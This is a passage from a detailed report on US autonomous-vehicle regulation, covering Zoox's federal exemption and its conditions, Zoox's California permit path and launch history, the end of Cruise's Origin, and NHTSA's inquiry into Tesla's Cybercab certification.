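But a faster decision probably wouldn't have saved the Origin. If NHTSA had granted the exemption in the summer of 2023, Cruise would still have needed state approval for the new vehicle, and the DMV's suspension in October would have stopped driverless Origins in California as well as Bolts. The exemption would also have capped production at 2,500 vehicles a year, too few to spread the cost of a dedicated vehicle very widely.

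The collision didn't immediately end the project either. In November 2023 Cruise told employees that the Origins it had already built would be enough for when it was ready to expand again. This suggests that Cruise still expected to use the vehicle, though the statement may have been partly an attempt to reassure them. Cruise never regained the driverless permits it needed to do so.

By July 2024 GM was citing cost and regulation as its reasons for dropping the Origin in favor of a new Bolt. A spokesperson said the Bolt would be cheaper and easier to produce in large numbers, and would avoid the Origin's "uncertain path to regulatory compliance," WDEZ reported. The explanation is plausible, although GM had an interest in blaming regulators instead of Cruise's conduct. The collision had already ended Cruise's driverless service, and the Origin had no approval date, so it was easy to cut.

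The wait for federal approval doesn't explain the closure in December, because GM gave up the Bolt robotaxi too. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then, anyone in Waymo's Los Angeles service area could use its service, while Cruise still had no driverless permits in California. The wait did keep the Origin from carrying paying passengers before the collision, and it helped persuade GM to replace the Origin with the Bolt afterwards. The collision and Cruise's handling of it left GM paying for a robotaxi company with no driverless service in its home state, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi work within 14 months.

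## Zoox's federal exemption

NHTSA decided Zoox's petition in a little over 11 months, though it never decided GM's two. On July 30, 2026, the agency granted Zoox the first Part 555 exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle without manual controls, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The exemption took effect the next day and runs until July 31, 2028.

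### The grounds for an exemption

Section 30113 of the vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA grant temporary exemptions, which the agency does under its Part 555 regulations. The four grounds below come from NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), and the limits come from its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*.

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit | Longest term |
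|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and complying would cause substantial hardship | Open only to companies that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the past year | Three years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help it develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year | Two years |
| Low emissions | The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | Two years |
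| Equal overall safety | Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards | 2,500 vehicles a year | Two years |

Whichever ground a company chooses, NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and fits the aims of the safety statute. It has to publish the application, invite comments and explain its decision.

Zoox sought its exemption on the ground that its vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets the federal standards. Nuro had used the low-emission ground, which allows some loss of safety as long as the loss isn't unreasonable, for its delivery vehicle. Zoox may have had the same option because its vehicle is also electric, but a company that wants to carry people has good reason to claim equal safety.

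The word "overall" means that a vehicle can fall short of one standard and make up for it elsewhere, and NHTSA invites applicants to describe safety features that the law doesn't require. There is no formula for such trade-offs, so they depend on the agency's judgment.

Zoox may put up to 2,500 exempt vehicles into commercial use in any 12-month period, or 5,000 over the exemption's two years. Some reports wrongly give 2,500 as the total, but NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the limit applies to each year. Zoox has only about 105 vehicles, but the cap could matter later because its Hayward plant can reportedly build four times as many vehicles a year as the exemption allows.

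The two-year limit applies to manufacturing. Zoox can keep running exempt vehicles after July 2028, but NHTSA's terms apply to each one for as long as it exists. To keep building them, Zoox must apply for a renewal. If it submits a complete application by June 1, 2028, 60 days before the term ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

### Self-certification and the 2023 inquiry

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable federal standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary of the agency's later inquiry, called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a vehicle itself.

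NHTSA could challenge Zoox's certification only after the company had made it. On September 6, 2022, the agency ordered Zoox to explain the basis for the certification. Zoox replied in November, and on March 3, 2023, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry covering 64 vehicles. Agency staff inspected two of them. In December 2024, NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations.

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. NHTSA had already accepted that a self-driving vehicle doesn't need a driver's seat or every manual control, and Zoox argued that this could make the remaining requirements ambiguous. NHTSA held that the vehicle still needed certain hand and foot controls, as well as visibility aids such as windshield wipers and mirrors.

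Zoox's reading makes practical sense, because a mirror is useless in a vehicle that nobody drives. But a requirement still applies when it is no longer useful. If manufacturers could decide for themselves which requirements to follow on that basis, they would have little need for exemptions.

Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption on June 5, 2025, on the understanding that it could keep its vehicles on the road in the meantime. It expected approval to resolve the inquiry. NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the inquiry on August 4. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards. It had already taken some of its 2023 models off public roads.

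NHTSA still called the violations "apparent" when it closed the inquiry, so it never settled whether Zoox's certification was valid. By then, the vehicles had operated for more than two years under a certification that NHTSA doubted. If Zoox had filed for a Part 555 exemption in 2022, it might have waited as long as GM did.

### What the demonstration exemption allowed

Section 30114(a) of the safety statute lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. Until April 2025 the agency used this power only for imported vehicles, because its regulations covered only imports. From 2016 through 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles under this section. A company that built its prototypes abroad could therefore get them onto American roads more easily than Zoox, which builds in California.

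| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Forbidden by NHTSA's conditions | Allowed |
| Vehicles covered | Only those that NHTSA lists | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Public comment | None required | Required |
| Time from Zoox's application to approval | 60 days | About 11 months |

Zoox argued in its request that section 30114 doesn't expressly prohibit commercial activity, and it noted that in January 2025 the agency had considered allowing some. But Zoox said it wouldn't collect fares through its app during the demonstration, so the argument made no immediate difference.

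NHTSA (2025) also limited Zoox to specified areas and to roads with speed limits of no more than 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 around Las Vegas. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to stop any vehicle. Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering it.

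Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day. It had five business days to report a traffic citation, an unexpected lane departure, or a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Monthly reports covered mileage, system failures, lost connections and hard braking. These reports gave NHTSA more information about Zoox's driving than it gets about most robotaxi fleets, because the agency's nationwide reporting order covers only crashes.

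The conditions also barred driving in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in winds above 25 miles per hour. The Zoox vehicle that drove into smoke in June 2026 didn't necessarily break the rules, which allowed a vehicle to deviate temporarily to deal safely with unexpected conditions. But these restrictions work only if the system recognizes bad weather or smoke in time.

The demonstration exemption was due to expire on August 4, 2026, four days after the commercial one took effect.

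### The commercial application and the eight standards

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after NHTSA closed the inquiry. NHTSA announced the application in September and then asked for more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. Zoox's replies in January 2026 included a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide. In March the agency requested public comments by April 10 in a Federal Register notice, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*.

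The exemption covers parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* lists the main features involved.

| Standard | What it requires | Why Zoox's vehicle falls short | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears frost and mist from the windshield | It lacks the required system because nobody drives by looking through the glass | Cameras, radar and laser sensors |
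| 104, wiping and washing | Powered windshield wipers and a washer | It has no wipers, for the same reason | The same sensors |
| 108, lamps and reflectors | Lights that other people can see, and controls such as a switch between high and low beams | Some requirements assume that a driver operates the lights | The automated driving system (ADS) operates them |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a backup camera display for the driver | It has no mirrors and no driver to watch a display | The sensors watch the area behind the vehicle |
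| 135, brakes | A brake pedal, and stops within set distances | It has no pedal | The ADS applies the brakes |
| 201, interior impacts | Surfaces that protect people's heads in a crash, including padded sun visors | It has no sun visors | Nothing, since no driver needs shade |
| 205, window glass | Safe glass, and a windshield that resists scratches and doesn't distort the view | It doesn't meet some of the scratch and distortion limits | The sensors, which don't rely on a driver's view |
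| 208, crash protection | Seat belts, airbags and an airbag warning label, normally on the sun visor | It has no visor to put the label on | Zoox's own airbag label |

The "occupant crash protection" part of the exemption concerns only where the airbag label goes, and doesn't excuse Zoox from protecting passengers in a crash. Most of the other items help a driver see. Removing them does little harm if the sensors work, but if the sensors fail, nobody in the vehicle can take over by looking out of the window. The brake standard deserves closer attention because every vehicle needs brakes, with or without a human driver.

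### Braking without a pedal

Standard 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a vehicle without a pedal fails it no matter how quickly it stops.

The standard also sets stopping distances. In the main test, a driver brakes on a dry road, pressing the pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons (about 15 to 112 pounds). If the vehicle is traveling at *V* kilometers per hour, it must stop within *S* meters:

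*S* = 0.10*V* + 0.0060*V*²

The limit on stopping distance from 100 kilometers per hour (62 mph) is 70 meters. It allows 10 meters for the brakes to take hold, which is the distance the vehicle covers in 0.36 seconds at its original speed. The other 60 meters are the distance it needs to stop while slowing at a steady 6.4 meters per second squared, about two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity.

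Engineers can't run this braking test as written on a vehicle without a pedal, but they can use the computer to apply full braking and measure the stopping distance from that moment. If the vehicle stops within 70 meters, its brakes perform as well as the standard requires. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives stopping distance as an example of what NHTSA can properly compare when it considers an exemption.

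Backup braking is harder to replace. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still slow it by pushing harder on the pedal. The standard tests this too, and allows 168 meters to stop from 100 kilometers per hour. Zoox's passengers have no pedal, so the vehicle needs another way to brake when part of the system fails. It must also detect the failure itself, because there is no driver to respond to a red warning light. In its guidance, NHTSA suggests that applicants describe their backup brakes, the hardest braking the ADS can apply and the shortest distance in which it can stop the vehicle from top speed.

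Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential. The public versions are redacted, so outsiders can't check all the evidence behind the agency's finding.

The brake test does not measure how soon the system applies the brakes. At 45 miles per hour, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 39 meters. If the system detects a pedestrian one second late, the vehicle travels another 20 meters before it starts to slow. In the 2023 collision, Cruise's car braked so late that even excellent brakes could not have stopped it in time.

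### The comments, and what NHTSA said it couldn't require

NHTSA received 120 comments on the petition. Supporters included the R Street Institute, CTA and MEMA, which represents vehicle suppliers. MEMA (2026) wanted the agency to use exemptions to allow new designs. CTA argued that self-driving vehicles would help older and disabled people get around and would reduce crashes caused by human error.

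The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* cited jobs and research, and asked for approval on the presumption that Zoox met the agency's safety requirements. NHTSA had to decide whether it did. Many of the benefits supporters described would come from any good robotaxi, including one with a steering wheel. They are relevant to the public interest but do little to show that Zoox's vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards.

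The AFL-CIO's transportation arm, TTD, strongly cautioned NHTSA against approving the exemption and worried about the precedent it would set. TTD pointed out that a manufacturer must either certify that a vehicle meets the standards or show an equal level of safety. Transportation unions have an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, but their objection is more relevant to the legal test than the arguments about mobility and innovation are.

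NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's case, finding that complying with the eight standards would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets them all. But it didn't hold the driving software to a higher standard than the law sets for other vehicles. According to Axios, the agency wrote that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding an exemption, and that no federal performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver.

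There is a good argument that NHTSA shouldn't make Zoox's exemption depend on how well its software drives. Suppose Zoox fitted its vehicle with a steering wheel, pedals, mirrors and the other missing equipment, and never used any of it. The vehicle could then meet the federal standards with the same software, and NHTSA couldn't block its sale on the grounds that it drove poorly. This is already true of Waymo's converted cars. If NHTSA demanded better driving from Zoox, it would be regulating the software only because the vehicle lacked that equipment.

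But the statutory test is "overall" safety, and a vehicle without controls depends entirely on its automated driving system (ADS). A person can still drive a Waymo car after a failure because it has a steering wheel. NHTSA must also find that an exemption is in the public interest, and its guidance suggests that applicants submit their ADS's testing history, including deaths and injuries, partly to help with that finding. Since the agency asks for this record, it can presumably take a bad one into account.

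The agency's statement is therefore convincing only in a narrow sense. NHTSA can't require Zoox to pass a driving test that compliant vehicles don't have to pass. It can still refuse an exemption that would be against the public interest, restrict how the vehicles operate, and order a recall if their software proves unsafe on the road. NHTSA says its follow-up on crash reports prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, a figure that includes driver-assistance systems.

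Safety advocates think this leaves too much until later. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe" and that the government seemed to have "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment. Her first claim is too strong for the whole industry, since Waymo has published substantial evidence that its cars reduce injuries, but it is fairer to Zoox, which has no comparable public record. The exemption shows that NHTSA considers the vehicle equivalent to a compliant one, but it doesn't show that Zoox's software drives as well as a person or as well as Waymo's.

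### Operational Authorizations

NHTSA deals with automated driving mainly through the conditions it attaches to the exemption. In the past it attached conditions to few exemptions, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. Fixed conditions suited conventional cars, but robotaxi companies often start in a small area at low speed and expand as the software improves. Writing conditions in advance for everything a vehicle might later do had slowed NHTSA's reviews.

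The exemption now permanently requires Zoox to follow an Operational Authorization, a separate document with the detailed rules for its current service. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption, so Zoox can start commercial operations immediately. To expand into a new city or add a capability that the authorization doesn't cover, Zoox asks NHTSA for a change. NHTSA can also tighten the rules if safety problems appear.

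Many of the conditions continue those of the demonstration exemption, according to Baker Donelson's summary. Trained remote assistants must always be available. The vehicles can't operate in adverse weather, and children under eight can't ride alone. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, report crashes with data and video, and file monthly reports on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and the system switching off. Remote operators must also be based in the United States, and Zoox must publish a map of where its vehicles operate, according to Carscoops (2026), citing Reuters.

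NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. If it identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order every vehicle to stop operating, which Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch" requirement. To end the exemption itself, NHTSA must find that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety statute, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone can petition the agency to end the exemption.

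This is a sensible way to supervise software that changes every few weeks or months. It probably also helped NHTSA decide faster, because the agency could review Zoox's current service without settling the terms of a much larger one. A year of dealing with Zoox over the demonstration fleet must have helped too, and so did the administration's wish to speed up the rollout of self-driving vehicles.

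The drawback is less public scrutiny. NHTSA asked for comments on what kinds of terms to set but didn't propose specific ones in its March notice. It can expand Zoox's service later by issuing a new authorization, which it will publish but doesn't have to open for comment. A city could learn of an expansion after NHTSA had approved it, although in California Zoox would still need state permits.

Zoox also bears some risk, because it may invest in thousands of vehicles that it can use only as long as NHTSA allows. A company with compliant vehicles needs no such authorization, so Zoox's fleet is under closer federal supervision than Waymo's much larger one.

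### Vehicles built before the exemption

When Zoox applied, the regulation, as NHTSA quotes it, limited Part 555 exemptions to "vehicles manufactured on and after the effective date." Zoox had built its demonstration fleet before July 31, 2026. Under the old wording, it would have had to build new vehicles before it could charge a fare, even if identical to those already on the road.

On the day the exemption took effect, NHTSA changed its rules to let its administrator decide whether an exemption covers vehicles built earlier. It used an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Axios reported that Zoox could convert its existing fleet to commercial service.

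The change is easy to defend on safety grounds, since building a vehicle a day later doesn't make it safer. It also avoids scrapping usable vehicles. But NHTSA fitted its general rules closely to Zoox's needs, and the public could comment only after Zoox had benefited. NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, asked for more time to respond.

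### Plans for a federal driving standard

A federal standard for driving would let NHTSA judge an automated driving system before it carried the public. On March 10, 2026, the agency announced that it was starting to develop one. A consortium called A2SCEND will support the work by gathering data and expert advice over three years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA also intends to use the data that Zoox reports to help develop national rules, according to Baker Donelson.

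The standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Manufacturers must also be able to tell from the test procedures whether their vehicles comply. The brake test makes this clear because it checks whether a vehicle stops within 70 meters. Driving is much harder to reduce to such tests. NHTSA could require a vehicle to stop for a dummy that moves off a curb at a set distance, but a company could tune its software to the test. Passing wouldn't show what the vehicle would do in a situation the test's designers hadn't imagined, such as another car throwing a pedestrian into its path.

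Other countries are relying more on safety cases. On June 24, 2026, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global technical regulation on self-driving vehicles. The draft NHTSA published in January required a safety case, a system for managing safety within the company, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. These requirements can cover more situations than a track test, but somebody has to judge whether the company's argument is good enough, which is difficult to combine with self-certification.

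If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish in 2029. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, so NHTSA will probably have to decide whether to renew it before a federal driving standard exists.

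## Zoox's launch dates and its remaining steps in California

Zoox planned to start charging passengers in Las Vegas about two weeks after it received its federal exemption. More than four months after the exemption, its rides in San Francisco are still free. California requires a company to get approval from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides, and Zoox has approval from only one.

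### The 2020 target

Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer, and Jesse Levinson, an engineer, founded Zoox in 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that in March 2016 Zoox became the 12th company with a California permit to test with a safety driver. It tested its software in converted Toyota Highlanders while it designed its own vehicle.

In September 2018 Zoox told the San Francisco Chronicle that it planned to offer a robotaxi service in the city in 2020, according to GovTech. That December the CPUC gave Zoox the first permit in its new pilot program for cars with safety drivers. Bert Kaufman, Zoox's head of corporate and regulatory affairs, said the company was heading for a commercial launch "toward the end of 2020," Connecticut Public (2018) reported. KQED described the planned service as fully autonomous.

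The permit let Zoox carry the public, but only for free and with a safety driver. Until then, companies testing in California could carry only their employees and contractors, according to TTNews. Zoox still needed permits from both state agencies to remove the driver.

Zoox was far from ready to launch a service by its target date of December 2020. Its 58 test vehicles drove 67,015 autonomous miles in San Francisco in 2019, or about three miles per vehicle per day, according to VentureBeat's *Zoox gains approval to test autonomous vehicles without safety drivers in California* (2020). Amazon bought the company for $1.2 billion in June 2020. In September, the DMV let Zoox test two vehicles without a safety driver in Foster City, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020). VentureBeat wrote that month that the company's next steps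 were unclear. Zoox unveiled its robotaxi in December.

A faster DMV decision might have helped a little, but the low mileage suggests that Zoox's technology wasn't ready for a paid service either.

### From employee rides to fares

The finished vehicle first ran on public roads in Foster City on February 11, 2023. Zoox said full-time employees would be able to ride between its offices starting that spring, Fortune (2023) reported.

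Zoox applied to the CPUC on July 19, 2023, for permission to carry the public without a safety driver, according to a letter it later sent the commission (Zoox (2025)). Its permit, as amended on February 21, 2024, includes the driverless pilot program (CPUC (2024)), so approval took about seven months. Zoox didn't use the permission in San Francisco until November 2025, 21 months later. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the company's robotaxi had arrived in the city in November 2024, but only employees could ride, and only in a small area centered on the SoMa neighborhood.

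The CPUC therefore wasn't responsible for the last part of the delay. A more likely cause is the federal dispute over Zoox's self-certification, which NHTSA didn't close until August 2025. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September and in San Francisco in November.

The table compares Zoox's main announcements with what happened.

| Announced | What Zoox said | Launch stage | Outcome |
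|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | A robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2020 | Paid public driverless rides | Free rides since November 2025; no fares by December 2026 |
| December 2018 | A commercial launch toward the end of 2020 | Paid public driverless rides | Fares in Las Vegas, planned for mid-August 2026 and confirmed by September 11 |
| February 2023 | Rides between its offices from spring 2023 | Employee rides | First run on February 11, 2023 |
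| November 2024 | Las Vegas next for public rides | Free public driverless rides | September 2025 |
| July 2026 | Fares in Las Vegas in August | Paid public driverless rides | Planned for the week of August 10; exact first day unconfirmed |
| November 2026 | A Los Angeles waitlist in 2027 | Free public driverless rides | Pending |

Zoox collected its first fare about five years and seven months after the end of 2020. In San Francisco, the city it originally named, paid service is almost six years late and has yet to start. If the 2018 statement meant any driverless public service, paid or free, Zoox delivered it in San Francisco almost five years late. Zoox's later announcements were more accurate, but it made them much closer to the event and usually promised a smaller step.

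### What happened in Las Vegas

On August 5, 2026, Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) called these the first paid rides in the United States in vehicles without human controls. By September 11, Zoox's fares were slightly higher than those of standard Uber and Lyft trips, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

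The service also reached Harry Reid International Airport on September 3. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported that this was the company's first airport and that passengers could ride between the airport and the Strip.

Nevada also divides the work between two state agencies. Its DMV oversees autonomous vehicle testing, and under a 2017 law the Nevada Transportation Authority licenses companies that carry passengers in driverless cars. The DMV gave Zoox permission to test in 2019. On July 30, 2026, Zoox was still working with regulators in both Nevada and California to meet the requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported. Six days later it had a start date for Las Vegas, so Nevada can't have delayed it for long after the federal exemption arrived.

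California's approvals have to come one after another. Zoox couldn't complete its application for a DMV deployment permit before July 30, and it needed that permit before it could get one from the CPUC. This order lets each agency rely on the previous decision, but a delay at any stage postpones the first paid ride.

### The permits Zoox holds in California

In September 2026 Zoox said it had applied for the DMV deployment permit. "It is a couple-month process," Carly Wyatt, a Zoox vice president, told The New York Times, as TechSpot reported. The DMV has since approved the application, and its list of companies authorized to deploy autonomous vehicles as of November 5 includes Zoox (California DMV, 2026). The approval therefore came at most 14 weeks after the federal exemption.

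| Permit | Agency | Zoox's status in the latest records |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Held; first issued in March 2016 |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Held; first issued in September 2020 |
| Deployment | DMV | Held by November 5, 2026 |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Held; first issued in December 2018 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Held since February 2024 |
| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Not held |
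| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Not held; no application by February 25, 2026, and any later one is unconfirmed |

The CPUC's permit list is undated, but TechSpot also reported in September that Zoox had no permission to charge for rides in California, and Zoox's San Francisco rides were still free in December.

Those free rides depend on the CPUC's driverless pilot permit, which depends on the DMV's driverless testing permit. The CPUC renewed Zoox's permit for both pilot programs in December 2024, and it runs until December 21, 2027 (CPUC, 2024). The pilot rules forbid fares, so Zoox can't charge its current riders even with the new DMV deployment permit.

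Zoox also runs its pilot service under exemptions from the CPUC's inspection and commercial registration rules. It must carry out "functionally equivalent" inspections instead of the standard ones. The commission granted the registration exemption again in February 2025 (amended permit, CPUC 2025). In a letter that August, Zoox (2025) updated its inspection request to reflect the federal demonstration exemption. Both CPUC exemptions were limited to 12 months, so Zoox must have needed renewals or new ones to keep carrying passengers through 2026.

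### The start in Santa Monica

Zoox's Santa Monica operation, announced in November 2026, is still open only to employees and their friends and relatives. The friends and relatives probably ride under the CPUC's driverless pilot permit.

Zoox has run test vehicles in Los Angeles since spring 2025, Hall reported. The waitlist planned for 2027 would lead to an early rider program like the one in San Francisco. Zoox hasn't announced a date for fares in Los Angeles.

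Santa Monica can't refuse the service, but its dispute with Waymo shows that it can make a robotaxi service difficult to operate. After neighbors complained about noise and glare from two Waymo charging lots, the city council declared the lots' overnight operations a public nuisance in November 2025. A judge barred those operations in July 2026, but an appeals court paused the order in September. Zoox will also need somewhere to park and charge its vehicles, so it has a practical reason to start small and maintain good relations with the city.

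### The shortest route to a paid ride in San Francisco

Zoox's remaining approval is the CPUC's driverless deployment permit. Assuming its federal and DMV permissions cover paid service in San Francisco, the shortest lawful sequence is:

1. Zoox submits a Tier 3 advice letter and a passenger safety plan.
2. The public has 20 days to protest.
3. CPUC staff publish a draft resolution, on which the public normally has 30 days to comment.
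4. The commissioners vote. If they approve, Zoox can charge its first fare once it meets any conditions and has its permit.

If staff had a draft ready when the protest period ended, the commissioners could vote after about 50 days. Both previous applicants waited much longer. According to the CPUC, Cruise applied on November 5, 2021, and won approval 209 days later, on June 2, 2022. Waymo waited 241 days.

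| Approval | Zoox | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Federal exemption | About 11 months | Nuro: almost 16 months; GM withdrew its first petition and had no decision on its second after 29 months |
| DMV deployment permit, counted from the driverless testing permit | About six years | Nuro: eight months; Cruise: 11 months; Waymo: almost three years |
| CPUC driverless deployment permit, counted from the application | Not yet approved | Cruise: 209 days; Waymo: 241 days |

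The DMV figures include the time each company spent testing and preparing its application, so they don't measure how quickly the department works. According to the California DMV, Cruise had tested with safety drivers since 2015 and received a driverless testing permit in October 2020, while Waymo had tested with them since 2014 and received its permit in October 2018. Zoox took longer than either to go from driverless testing to deployment, partly because its vehicle needed a federal exemption.

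If Zoox applied to the CPUC on December 7, 2026, approval would come in early July 2027 at Cruise's pace or early August at Waymo's. If it applied as soon as it had the DMV permit, possibly as early as mid-September, approval would come in April at Cruise's pace. A first fare in San Francisco between April and August 2027 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it rests on only two earlier cases. The commission has shown little sign of becoming faster. Its staff took 198 days to approve Waymo's latest expansion, although that approval didn't need a commission vote (CPUC (2026)).

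Wyatt's "couple-month process" was a fair description of the DMV's review, but not of everything Zoox needs before it can charge in San Francisco.

The vehicle itself creates two further problems. Zoox's registration and inspection exemptions cover only the pilot. For a paid service, Zoox would have to register its vehicles commercially and, unless the commissioners have adopted Baker's inspection proposal, get a new inspection exemption from them. The commissioners could consider that exemption at the same time as the application, so neither problem has to add months.

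### Fleet, factory and recalls

Zoox had about 100 robotaxis in September 2026, while Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles. Zoox's fleet has grown slowly since 2023, when an NHTSA inquiry covered 64 vehicles. It now serves Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin, Miami and Los Angeles, with an average of about 20 vehicles per market.

Zoox's factory isn't the main limit. It opened in June 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Zoox seeks feds' approval to launch a fleet of driverless taxis*. At its full capacity of 10,000 vehicles a year, it could replace the entire fleet in four days. The Associated Press described that output as something Amazon hopes to reach eventually, so the plant may not be able to build that fast yet. Zoox also had little reason to build thousands of vehicles before it could charge fares.

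Zoox's fleet is still busy enough to give the company useful experience. By June 2026 it had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles and carried about 350,000 passengers, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. By the end of July, Zoox was reporting more than half a million riders. In California, Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the CPUC's data, counted 50,433 driverless trip records from Zoox for April through June, or about 550 a day.

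Zoox has recalled its software several times. In April 2025 an empty robotaxi wrongly predicted a car's path in Las Vegas and collided with it, and Zoox updated the software in May. It issued another recall that month after an electric scooter rider hit a robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started moving again, though it didn't touch the rider. Cruise's car made a similar mistake in 2023. In December 2025 Zoox recalled 332 vehicles, including test cars, because they could cross the center line near intersections or block crosswalks.

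The July 2026 recall covered all 105 Zoox vehicles on public roads. Their software could fail to handle heavy smoke safely, as it had at the fire scene in June. The remedy was a software update, but exactly how it changed the vehicles' behavior is unconfirmed. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* described the incident as one of a series involving autonomous vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that month of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

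A similar defect could now have more serious consequences in California, because the DMV could immediately suspend Zoox's new deployment permit while a recall was open.

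## Tesla's Cybercab and the route without an exemption

Tesla has certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets federal safety standards, and it hasn't asked NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox tried the same approach in 2022. Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day.

The cap on exempt vehicles explains why Tesla wants to avoid an exemption. Elon Musk, its chief executive, plans to build Cybercabs by the millions, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). At the capped rate of 2,500 a year, the first million would take 400 years. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said on social media earlier in 2026 that the cap wouldn't apply to the Cybercab, but he gave no details (Roy, *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's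 Cybercab robotaxi service*, 2026).

### What Tesla has certified

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal standards. In an audit covering an estimated 1,000 cars, the agency will consider how far this claim relies on Tesla's own decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests, according to *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla had to answer under oath, list the requirements it considered inapplicable and justify each decision. It also had to hand over any evidence that the cars fail a standard, including tests it regarded as invalid.

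Three of the requests concern temporary controls. A carmaker could certify a car with a steering wheel and pedals attached, then remove them before carrying passengers. NHTSA hasn't accused Tesla of doing this, but it asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls and whether the certification depended on them. NHTSA describes the car as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which leaves that possibility open.

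Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Tesla responded but marked the entire file as confidential business information, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to infer its legal argument from NHTSA's questions and Tesla executives' statements.

### The standards NHTSA is rewriting

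Tesla may not need to win the argument if NHTSA changes the rules first. The agency has studied how 81 of its standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly self-driving ones, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. NHTSA's March 2022 changes dealt with protecting people in a crash, while the changes it now proposes deal mainly with avoiding crashes, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

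*Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (Tesla North, 2026) described the Cybercab as complying with "updated" federal standards. That is misleading because the updates that matter most to the Cybercab were still proposals or plans.

| Standard | Requirement that assumes a human driver | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | A display of the selected gear | No display needed | Proposed |
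| 103 and 104, windshield | Defrosting and wiping for the driver's view | Both become optional | Proposed in March 2026 |
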